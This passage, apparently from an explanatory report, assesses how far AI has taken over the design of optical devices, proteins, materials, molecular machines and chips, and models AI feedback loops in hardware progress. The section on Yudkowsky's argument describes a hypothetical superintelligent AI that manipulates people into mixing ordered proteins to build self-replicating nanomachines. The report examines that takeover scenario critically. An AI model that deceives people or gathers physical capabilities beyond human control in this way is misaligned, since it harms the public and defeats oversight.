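Testing the cells one at a time would take a million simulations, but the adjoint method needs only two. In the first simulation, light enters as it would in the real device. In the second, light starts at the exit and travels backwards. For each cell, the program multiplies the two electric fields:

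effect of adding silicon ∝ Re(E_forward · E_backward)

A cell has a large effect if a lot of light reaches it from the entrance and light leaving it would easily reach the exit. The program adds silicon where the result is positive, removes it where the result is negative, and repeats this several hundred times. If each round required two one-minute simulations, 300 rounds would take ten hours. The program must also make every cell fully solid or fully empty and avoid details too small for the factory to print.

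### From simulated to manufactured optical devices

Inverse-designed patterns are irregular, which makes them hard to manufacture. Schul and colleagues report that the patterns often break factories' rules and that slight manufacturing errors can spoil their performance. *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow for Yield-Optimized Inverse-Designed Large-Scale Electronic-Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026) adds that a small error in a sensitive place can matter more than the pattern's overall accuracy.

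*Versatile Sleeve-and-Bulk Fabrication of Inversely Designed Nanophotonic Structures* (Mai, Sarode and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that reproduced three different devices with more than 90% fidelity, without tuning for each one. That could save a lot of laboratory work, but the remaining errors could still fall in sensitive parts of a device.

Designers can also account for manufacturing errors by simulating the intended pattern along with versions etched slightly too much and too little, then looking for a design that works in all three cases. Another method starts the search from a shape that already works. In one study that Schul and colleagues review, 87% of the devices designed this way met the factory's rules, compared with 13% from the usual method. Google has reported consistent performance across 34 chips from a commercial factory, each with a device that separates four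 wavelengths of light.

These devices have improved a great deal since 2015, but not in every respect. The first inverse-designed device separated two wavelengths 250 nanometres apart, and the unwanted light in each channel was about 8% as strong as the wanted light. A device from 2025 separated wavelengths only 15 nanometres apart and reduced the unwanted light to less than 0.01%. But it took up 18 times the area, and its worse channel let through about 41% of the light, compared with 58% in 2015.

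People still choose the starting pattern and define the goal, and they find a suitable size for the device by trial and error. Schul and colleagues expect AI to help with these choices but not to replace skilled researchers. The rise from 13% to 87% gives their view some support, because it came from starting with a shape already known to work. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) lists designing whole optical circuits as a further challenge, because a program would also have to choose the devices, connect them and allow for heat and packaging.

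Filling in the pattern of a small optical device is already in the AI period by the budget test, since nobody would pay an engineer to set a million cells by hand. A conventional program does most of this work, as it does for routing on a chip. The design of a complete optical device is still in the Cyborg period.

### How a diffusion model designs a protein

Many recent protein-design programs use diffusion, a method that also produces AI-generated images. Developers take known protein structures, add random noise to the positions of the atoms, and train a neural network to estimate the noise. In a simple version, each coordinate x becomes

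x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is a random number and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Suppose x is 2, a is 0.81 and ε is −1. The noisy coordinate is 0.9 × 2 − 0.436, or 1.364. If the network estimates ε correctly, the program can work backwards to 2.

Suppose a designer wants a binder, a protein that sticks to a particular spot on a virus. The program keeps the virus protein fixed and places a cloud of random points next to it. The network estimates the noise in the cloud, the program removes a little of it, and these two steps repeat many times. The cloud gradually becomes the backbone of a new protein that fits against the virus.

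The backbone still needs a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. Some systems use a second program, such as ProteinMPNN, to choose the sequence, while others produce the backbone and the sequence together. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 then predicts how the chain will fold and whether it will sit against the target as intended.

Researchers often report success at this stage, before anyone has made the protein. *CODesign* (2026), a study of a system that produces backbone and sequence together, counts a design as successful if it meets three conditions. AlphaFold2's expected error in the position of the binder relative to the target must be below 0.7 nanometres, its confidence must be above 0.9 out of 1, and the predicted binder must differ from the design by less than 0.15 nanometres. A design could meet all three conditions and still fail to bind in the laboratory.

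*ProtDBench* (2026) compares the predictions of two structure predictors with laboratory results for binders designed with RFdiffusion, a program published in 2023. It measures precision, the share of selected designs that bind, and recall, the share of binding designs that the predictor selects. Suppose 20 of 100 designs bind, and a predictor selects 30 designs, including 15 of the binders. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. A laboratory that could run only 30 tests would find 15 binders by testing the selected designs and about six by choosing at random.

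### Laboratory success rates

Success rates in the laboratory have risen quickly. Before diffusion models, so few designs worked that researchers often had to test very large numbers of them and then improve the ones that bound. RFdiffusion raised the rate to about 19% across five targets. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, had success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target.

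*SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reports success rates of 70% to 80% on two targets of medical interest. Some of its proteins bound at picomolar concentrations, about a thousand times lower than the nanomolar concentrations that earlier designs often reached only after further laboratory work. ByteDance tested its own system, and two targets are too few to show how it would do on difficult ones. Rates from different groups are also hard to compare, because the groups chose different targets and may have defined binding differently.

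A high success rate greatly reduces the value of expert advice on individual designs. If 70% of designs bind, three independent designs have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. If only 10% bind, a laboratory would need 22 designs for a 90% chance, and an expert who could spot the bad ones would save a lot of money. For easy targets, choosing a binder's amino acids is therefore probably in the AI period, although nobody has tested this by giving AI and the best human-AI teams equal budgets.

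Designing a useful medicine is still in the Cyborg period. People choose the disease, the target and often the exact spot where the protein should bind. They also run the laboratory tests and decide what to do with the results. The protein must survive in the body without provoking a harmful immune response, and testing for this takes much longer than testing whether it binds.

DNA origami needed less AI because its base-pairing rule is simple. In 2009 Shawn Douglas and colleagues released caDNAno, a program that lets designers lay out the strands on a screen. In 2016 Mark Bathe's group at MIT published DAEDALUS, which takes a three-dimensional shape and works out the strands automatically. For the shapes DAEDALUS covers, AI has taken over choosing the bases in the same sense that it has taken over choosing logic gates. People still decide what the object is for, and designing one that moves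 or carries a drug is much less standardized.

### GNoME, A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME program had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 381,000 of them stable. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known crystals with the same atoms has lower energy. GNoME used a neural network to estimate the energies of candidates, checked the most promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations, and trained the network further on the results. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, about 0.2% of the stable ones.

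Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists in California, examined some of the predictions in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals, with one element swapped for a similar one. Whether anyone needs a material cannot be judged from its low energy.

Researchers at Berkeley published a paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, at the same time as GNoME. A-Lab chose recipes using the scientific literature and the results of its own experiments. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. *Materials Informatics* (2026) reports that A-Lab made forty-odd inorganic compounds in 17 days.

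Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues argued in 2024 that none of these compounds was new. They concluded that about two-thirds were probably known materials in which different metals are mixed at random, which A-Lab's software had identified as new crystals in which each metal has its own place. The energy calculations made this mistake more likely because they describe a crystal at absolute zero, while the heat of a furnace tends to mix the atoms. Other papers now cite the study under different titles, with "novel materials" in *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction* (2026) and "inorganic materials" in *Self-Building Labs* (2026).

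The robots made the powders, which was an achievement. The mistake was in the checking, and experienced chemists found it by looking at the X-ray data. Their contribution was worth far more than a few extra days of robot time, so the discovery of new materials belongs in the Cyborg period.

### Newer self-driving laboratories

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the working cycle of a self-driving laboratory. The system records the current knowledge, chooses the next experiment, translates it into instructions for the equipment, carries them out, and uses the results to choose again. In a search for a better battery material, for example, it might heat one mixture at 600°C and another at 700°C, find that the second conducts better, and try 750°C next.

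Language-model agents now connect the parts of many automated laboratories. They can read manuals and write instructions, so engineers need less custom software for each task. But a wrong command from an agent can break equipment, waste scarce material or injure someone.

In 2026 researchers applied these systems to several narrow problems. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) concerns lithium compounds that conduct well but react with air. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) uses models that handle text and other kinds of data. The atomic-layer project uses computer vision to follow electron diffraction patterns while a crystal grows. *Materials Informatics* describes a system that maps which forms of a material exist under different conditions, comparing theory with experiment as it works.

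These systems can replace much routine laboratory work. To show that they are in the AI period, researchers would have to give chemists and AI agents the same robots and the same number of experiments, as Lam Research did with its simulated etching game. They would also have to show that people no longer improve the choice of material, since finding the best temperature for a useless compound does not solve the right problem.

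### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

Drexler set out the basis of molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argued that designing a protein should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because the designer can choose sequences that fold predictably. This prediction has held up well. He also proposed that designed proteins could act as the first molecular machines, which people could use to build better ones.

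Eleven years later, in *Nanosystems*, he analysed stiffer machines made largely of carbon. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a factory built from them would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet. Such a factory might fit on a desk. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that hoped to build one, it might run on electricity and simple chemicals such as propane.

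Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and there wouldn't be room. He added that the fingers would stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would instead hold a reactive molecule at the end of a tool and press it against the right spot. He also pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins step by step from genetic instructions.

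In their final exchange, in 2003, Smalley argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they didn't use enzymes. Drexler replied that they would work without water and use mechanical positioning to guide reactions. Both had a point. *grey goo is unlikely*, a later essay on self-replicating nanobots, mentions the complaint that Smalley invented an unworkable approach and then attacked it. But Drexler had no experiment showing that his alternative worked.

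The US National Academies reviewed the feasibility of molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). They accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might behave, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would achieve. They recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

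### Building with single atoms

Scientists had been moving single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". The microscope moves a very sharp tip across a surface and measures a small electric current. The xenon atoms rested on cold metal without forming strong bonds, so this was far from building a machine.

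Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who led the Nanofactory Collaboration, wanted to place carbon atoms on diamond. The Lifeboat Foundation published an estimate that a desktop factory would take 16 years and about $900 million, but that a poorly run project could take twice as long and cost at least ten times as much. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the physicist who writes as titotal found that the collaboration had planned to assemble complex structures in parallel by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the collaboration's publications were theoretical. It had also received much less money than it wanted.

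titotal called research on building diamond structures this way "fairly dead", but a reader replied that at least two private companies were working on it. One company in the wider field, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, has since published experiments, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, turned the usual microscope around. The moving part carries a flat piece of silicon, and tall molecules stand on the surface below it. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool that can change the silicon. The company first used such tools to remove hydrogen atoms.

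In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface. They cooled the equipment to 4 degrees above absolute zero and covered the silicon with hydrogen. They then removed two hydrogen atoms at a chosen place, which left two reactive spots. A tool molecule held a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. After removing the cap, the researchers moved the silicon towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre and took an image after each step. When the image changed, the carbon pair had usually moved from the tool to the silicon.

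They built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four transfers and repeated each transfer many times.

| Transfer | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89% to 96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% to 99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68% to 93% |

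If the transfers succeed independently, the sequence works about 70% of the time. The largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. A machine part might need thousands of transfers, and at a 93% success rate per transfer, the chance of completing even 1,000 without an error is less than one in 10^29. Raising that chance to 90% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000, unless the builder could find and correct mistakes along the way.

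Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, had less control on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then put a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that held the carbon pair, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size, and showed that it could also remove a stray atom left by an earlier mistake.

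These results partly answer Smalley. One molecule can put carbon in a chosen place without a set of fingers around it. But his worry about stickiness was reasonable, because the outcome depends on whether the carbon detaches from the tool or pulls away part of the surface. CBN also worked on silicon, whereas Freitas and Merkle's first milestone was to place carbon on diamond. Independent experiments would be valuable, because the company hopes to sell the technology and has applied for patents, and Blue and colleagues haven't made their data public.

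AI doesn't appear to have contributed much to this progress, so atom-by-atom construction is still in the Human period. Chemists designed the tools. Blue and colleagues say machine learning can help compare the microscope's images, but the only use of a language model they mention was to anticipate reviewers' comments.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, thinks an AI much more intelligent than people could develop molecular machines quickly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins and persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a tiny factory, which builds stronger machines that can copy themselves. An older version, which a reader quotes in reply to titotal's essay, has more stages. In that version, the proteins form something like a ribosome that the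 AI controls with sound, and each generation of machines builds a better one.

Yudkowsky offers this scenario as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, not as a forecast of the exact method. He thinks large improvements on biology are possible because relatively weak forces hold proteins in shape, while diamond has strong bonds throughout. Evolution also works mostly through small changes, each of which must leave the organism alive, whereas a designer can change many parts at once.

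These reasons support the claim that better machines could exist. To conclude that an AI could design them quickly, one must also assume that computers can calculate the chemistry, that proteins can provide a first step, and that the AI would need few experiments.

### Calculating the chemistry

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but solving them exactly is usually impossible. If 50 electrons can occupy 100 states, there are about 10^29 ways to arrange them, and an exact calculation may have to consider them all. Chemists therefore use approximations, most often density functional theory. In common versions of this method, a calculation for a system ten times larger takes about 1,000 times as long.

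titotal points out that good calculations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. One reader replied that a patient AI could wait for months, and another that AI might find much better approximations. Both replies are reasonable. A third reader saw a circular problem, since an AI might need nanotechnology to get enough computing power to invent nanotechnology.

CBN's experiments are a useful test of how well calculations predict which bond will break. For the tool with the germanium atom, Blue and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was only 0.029 electronvolts stronger than its new bond to the silicon, a difference they considered too small to predict the outcome. On the hydrogen-covered surface, the bond to the tool nearly always broke, although calculations for that surface had also found it to be slightly stronger. For the redesigned tool, the calculated difference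 was about 0.3 electronvolts. The researchers predicted that this tool would favour removing silicon, and it did so every time.

Designers can therefore use today's calculations as a guide when the differences are large. A machine that needs thousands of different reactions would include many close cases, so its designer would need better calculations, more experiments, or a design that avoids the close cases. An AI might be good at finding such a design, but nobody knows whether a complete factory could be designed that way.

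### Proteins as a first step

This assumption looks much more plausible than it did when Drexler wrote in 1981. Yudkowsky notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he heard this doubt less often after AlphaFold 2. AI can now also design proteins that bind to a chosen target, often on the first attempt.

Biology also shows that molecular machines can work. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells. It takes up to 200 steps a second, holding on with one "foot" while the other moves. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a smarter-than-human AI might redesign or repurpose such machines.

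But a binder only has to stick to its target. The proteins in Yudkowsky's first factory would have to pick up a reactive fragment, hold it in the right position, release it, and repeat this thousands of times. They would also have to do this in water or be able to work outside it. CBN's tools work in a near-perfect vacuum at very low temperatures, because their exposed carbon would soon react with other molecules. No known protein builds diamond, so the step from protein machines to diamond machines is the weakest part of the scenario.

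### Doing without experiments

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence would need much less evidence than people do. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he suggests a superintelligence could work out important laws of physics from a few frames of video. In *AGI Ruin*, an AI's first batch of proteins appears to work without a series of failed attempts.

Protein design offers little support for this. Today's programs learned from a public archive of more than 200,000 structures, most of which researchers had determined through years of laboratory work. Designers of diamond machines have no such archive. CBN's researchers also sometimes got an unintended structure when they tried to make the second four-atom chain. They could think of two ways it might have formed but needed more experiments to choose between them.

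An AI may not be able to skip those experiments, but it could finish them much sooner by running them in many self-driving laboratories at once. If it needed 10,000 experiments and each laboratory matched A-Lab's rate of about 2.4 a day, one laboratory would take more than 11 years. A hundred laboratories could finish in six weeks if the experiments didn't depend on each other. Extra laboratories would help much less if each new machine had to be built before the AI could test the next.

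### Other objections and replies

Some readers objected that titotal had studied what human researchers could do in the near future but said little about a far more intelligent AI. titotal reasonably replied that the essay investigated only one of Yudkowsky's proposed methods and wasn't meant to refute the danger from AI as a whole. The history of a small and underfunded project is weak evidence about what an AI could do with more money and skill, but the technical problems would remain.

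Others argued that an AI wouldn't need diamond machines to be dangerous, because it could use engineered bacteria. One reader answered that people should trust a conclusion slightly less when the mechanism first offered for it turns out not to work. Success with bacteria would mean that AI had become very good at biological design, but not that it was about to take over the design of molecular factories.

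*grey goo is unlikely* raises physical objections to microscopic machines that copy themselves outdoors. For example, such a machine couldn't keep one part very hot and another cool, as a 3D printer does, because the parts are so close together. It would also struggle to collect rare elements, just as a lack of iron often limits algae growth. These objections are weaker against a desktop factory, whose owner would supply the materials, power and cooling.

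Ben Snodin, who has a relevant doctorate, spent the equivalent of about nine months studying the subject. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), he gave advanced nanotechnology a 1% to 2% chance of arriving in the next couple of decades without transformative AI, and called this a "wild guess". The estimate excludes the kind of AI that Yudkowsky has in mind, so he and Snodin don't directly disagree. Snodin also thought there would probably be a long period of development with clear warning signs. CBN's carbon patterns could be an early one, although 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, has noted that the field attracts relatively little investment.

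### Designs that nobody can build

Suppose a team of chemists and an AI system each design a molecular bearing, and a simulator gives the AI's bearing a much better score. The AI could already be the better designer, but nobody could build the bearings to see whether they turn or jam. The high score might only reflect an error in the simulator, as can happen with surrogate models of chip layouts.

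The budget test doesn't help either. If the result must be a bearing that turns, $1,000 buys nothing, however the buyer splits it between people and AI. If the result is only a good score in a simulator, AI might well win every time, but the field would then be simulated bearings, not machines. A field that can't build or test its designs shouldn't count as being in the AI period, however good they look.

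Designers of full molecular factories cannot yet build and test their designs, but chemists can now make a new tool molecule for CBN and count how often it works. They could ask an AI system to design one that leaves its carbon on bare silicon more than 54% of the time, and compare it with the best tools that chemists can produce with and without AI.

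## What faster hardware design would change

Designing a chip in half the time doesn't get it into data centres in half the time, because a factory still has to make it and the owner still has to install it. Suppose a generation of chips takes D months to design, F months to manufacture and R months to install. If design becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, then by Amdahl's law the whole process becomes

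(D + F + R) / (D/k + F + R)

times faster. With 18 months of design, six of manufacture and six of installation, doubling the speed of design cuts the total from 30 months to 21, which is 1.43 times as fast. Even instant design would leave 12 months, for a speedup of 2.5.

Recent projects give a similar range. According to SemiAnalysis, Jalapeño took 16 months to reach tape-out, and most of its volume production will come about 24 months after that. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025 and began shipping it just 10 months later, in August 2026. The table assumes that Rubin took 18 months to design, the low end of the old norm that OpenAI's Richard Ho described.

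| Project | Months of design | Months after tape-out | Speedup if design takes half as long | Speedup if design is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 18 | 12, including installation | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| Jalapeño | 16 | 24, to most of the volume production | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Rubin | 18 (assumed) | 10, to the first shipments | 1.47 | 2.8 |

Rubin's speedups are too high because they leave out installation. Jalapeño's may be too low, because OpenAI spent some of the 24 months testing and revising the first version, and better AI could shorten that work too.

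### Shorter projects and more frequent generations

A shorter project doesn't necessarily mean that new chips come out more often, because companies work on several chips at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates Nvidia's Hopper generation to 2022, Blackwell to 2024 and Blackwell Ultra to 2025. With Rubin following in 2026, Nvidia must be starting each design before it finishes the last. OpenAI does the same. A revised version of its Jalapeño chip was already in the factory in August 2026, three months after OpenAI received the first chips.

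A company that spends 18 months on each chip design and releases one chip a year has an average of 1.5 designs under way. If AI cut the design time to nine months, the company could keep releasing one chip a year with half the design staff. With the same staff, it could release one every six months or design a second, more specialised chip each year. Its choice would depend on how many chips the factory could make and how many its customers wanted.

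More frequent chip generations would be valuable because progress tends to come in jumps. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But owners keep using their old chips after new ones appear. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

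A shorter project also helps designers predict what customers will need. Huxiu reports that companies must forecast AI workloads years in advance, and that models sometimes change so much in the meantime that the finished chip's architecture no longer suits them. On Jalapeño's schedule, halving the design time would shorten that forecast from 40 months to 32.

### How much of the progress comes from design

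AI that designs chips can speed up only the part of hardware progress that comes from design. Epoch AI attributes recent gains to better architectures, denser transistors and lower-precision arithmetic, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Rahman also credits both manufacturing and specialised design in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

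Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) allows a rough split between gains from manufacturing and gains from design. It reports that the speed of AI chips on ordinary 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, which is a 20-fold gain over ten years. That rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chips with special matrix units were on average another 8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast on 8-bit ones. If the 32-bit trend reflects manufacturing and the rest reflects design, design accounts for 41% to 46% of the doublings over those ten years. The true share is probably higher, because better design also contributed to the 32-bit trend.

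Nvidia's chief scientist gives design much more of the credit. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) breaks down a roughly 5,000-fold increase over 12 years in how fast a single Nvidia chip runs AI models.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32 times | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 times | 30% |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 times | 13% |
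| Skipping some of the zeros in a calculation | 2 times | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | 2 times | 8% |

By this count, design supplied nearly 80% of the doublings. The figures are Nvidia's own and probably understate manufacturing's contribution, because units that do more arithmetic at once need room on the chip, which denser transistors provide. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes an earlier model that predicted the speed of graphics processors from only their transistor size and number of cores.

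Shorter number formats are the largest item in Dally's list, but developers have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to counting each shorter format as faster hardware, which they say nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Dally still expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. A tenfold gain equals about eight years of progress at Epoch AI's long-run rate, at which performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.

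Better arithmetic circuits would add much less. Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If the 10% area saving in Jalapeño's matrix unit extended to a whole chip, and all the freed space went into extra performance, the gain would equal less than three months of progress at that rate. To have a larger effect, AI would have to improve the architecture, the stage where people still make most of the decisions.

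Manufacturing progress has also become less regular. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post, puts the gain in density from TSMC's 3-nanometre process at only about 35%, largely because the memory cells on the chip hardly shrank. If this continues, more of the improvement in chips will have to come from better design, and AI that can design chips will be worth more to chip companies.

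Separate memory chips have improved more slowly than processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, after ten years the arithmetic is about 130 times as fast, while the memory is about 8 times as large and as fast. A designer can partly compensate by moving less data, as OpenAI's architects did.

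### The research effort behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going. It divides chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

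Over four decades, chip research grew 18-fold, but the pace of progress did not increase. This seems to count against the idea that AI will greatly speed up hardware, though the same figures can also support it. Research doubled just over four times while transistor density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research came with about five doublings of density. If better chips could do the research themselves, each improvement in chips might increase the amount of research being done.

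### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, develop this idea. They work at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, and Hadshar also co-wrote the 2023 post on cyborg periods. They describe three loops in which AI helps to produce more capable AI:

- In the software loop, AI improves the methods and data that developers use to train and run AI.
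- In the chip technology loop, AI does all the research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and also mine the raw materials.

Davidson and colleagues measure progress in effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The table gives their estimates for each loop, though they call the numbers very rough.

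| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it speeds itself up | Growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new methods into factories, and many more to print the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 on Earth |

One estimate is that the software and chip technology feedback loops together have a 75% chance of speeding themselves up, rising to 90% if the chip production loop is included. These odds assume that no regulation or war gets in the way. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would increase chip production by another factor of 10^9.

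A feedback loop speeds itself up if doubling the research more than doubles the result. If AI research doubles a chip's performance in 18 months, twice as many AI researchers can run on the new chips. If each doubling of research gives five doublings of performance, the next performance doubling requires 15% more research than the first, and the larger workforce finishes it in 10.3 months. The two after that take 5.9 and 3.4 months. If each doubling of research gave only half a doubling of performance, the next performance doubling would require four times as much research as the first, and the larger workforce would need 36 months.

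Davidson and colleagues also use a figure of about five doublings for hardware, though they measure computing per dollar. They expect the ratio to be lower if only the thinking grows, and to fall further as chips approach physical limits, but probably to stay above one.

Chip technology is further from its limit than most engineers would plan for. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve about 100-fold with present methods. A million-fold gain would require approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy ordinary computing can use to erase one bit of information. According to Epoch AI, the efficiency of leading chips has doubled roughly every two to three years, so a 100-fold gain would take 13 to 20 years at that pace.

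### Objections to the loops

Factories could slow the chip technology loop even if research sped up as much as in the example. If making and installing each new generation takes 12 months, the cycles last 30, 22.3, 17.9 and 15.4 months, and never fall below 12. Even this is too optimistic, because a new generation doesn't immediately replace all existing chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

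They reply that AI would also find ways to shorten these delays. In their fastest scenario, software improves rapidly first, which produces AI that can redesign factories. In a slower one, software and chip technology aren't enough by themselves, and progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots build more factories. Neither scenario is a prediction, and the difference between them depends on how much clever planning can speed up physical work.

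A shortage of experiments is another difficulty. The historical ratio of five doublings comes from a period when companies added laboratories, equipment and test wafers along with researchers. A million AI researchers sharing today's equipment might have many more ideas than they could test. Good prior knowledge could make each test more useful, as in Lam Research's etching game, but the researchers would still need to run tests.

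Automating chip design would also start only part of the chip technology loop. Nvidia's engineers can send a new design to an existing factory, but a new ASML machine has to be built, installed and adjusted before it can print anything. Davidson and colleagues note this difference but treat the work as one loop because they expect AI to automate the fast parts early and then help with the slow ones. If AI took over design but not process research, chips would improve only until designers had made full use of existing factories.

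In a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call their analysis rough and say they are "less confident" in its methods and conclusions. The odds of 65% and 75% are therefore best read as a considered guess that hardware progress could speed itself up.

The feedback loops could also end quickly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that Davidson thinks the software loop will most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, with a chance of ten. Three years of progress in one would be a large change, but only a small part of the progress that he and his colleagues think is possible.

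### Factories, memory and power

Chip companies could now sell more chips than they can get factories to make. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three scarce inputs: wafers from TSMC's most advanced processes, packaging that joins several pieces of silicon, and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor). Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

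Most of the recent growth in computing has come from making more chips rather than better ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown to about 2.5 times its previous level each year since 2024. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, spending must have grown to about 1.7 times its previous level each year. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs show the same pattern over a single quarter of 2026. Their total computing power doubled while the number of chips rose by 65%, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful.

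Better hardware design can directly ease power constraints. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has more trouble finding electricity than money or floor space, which is why it designed Jalapeño for performance per watt. Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it, so some companies install gas turbines on site. In a one-gigawatt data centre full of Jalapeño chips, the revised version's 25% gain in performance per watt would provide about as much extra computing as another 250 megawatts of electricity.

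Cheaper chips would cut the cost of a data centre by a smaller percentage than chip prices fell, because a data centre also needs buildings, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If better design halved the price of servers without changing their speed or power use, the total cost would fall by 30%.

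### Custom chips and new competitors

Faster design could help smaller companies make their own chips. A company that spends $100 million on a design and $30 million on masks, and saves $2,000 on each chip compared with buying one, has to make 65,000 chips to break even. If AI cut the design cost by 90%, the company would need to make only 20,000. Free design would lower the number only to 15,000, because the masks would still cost $30 million.

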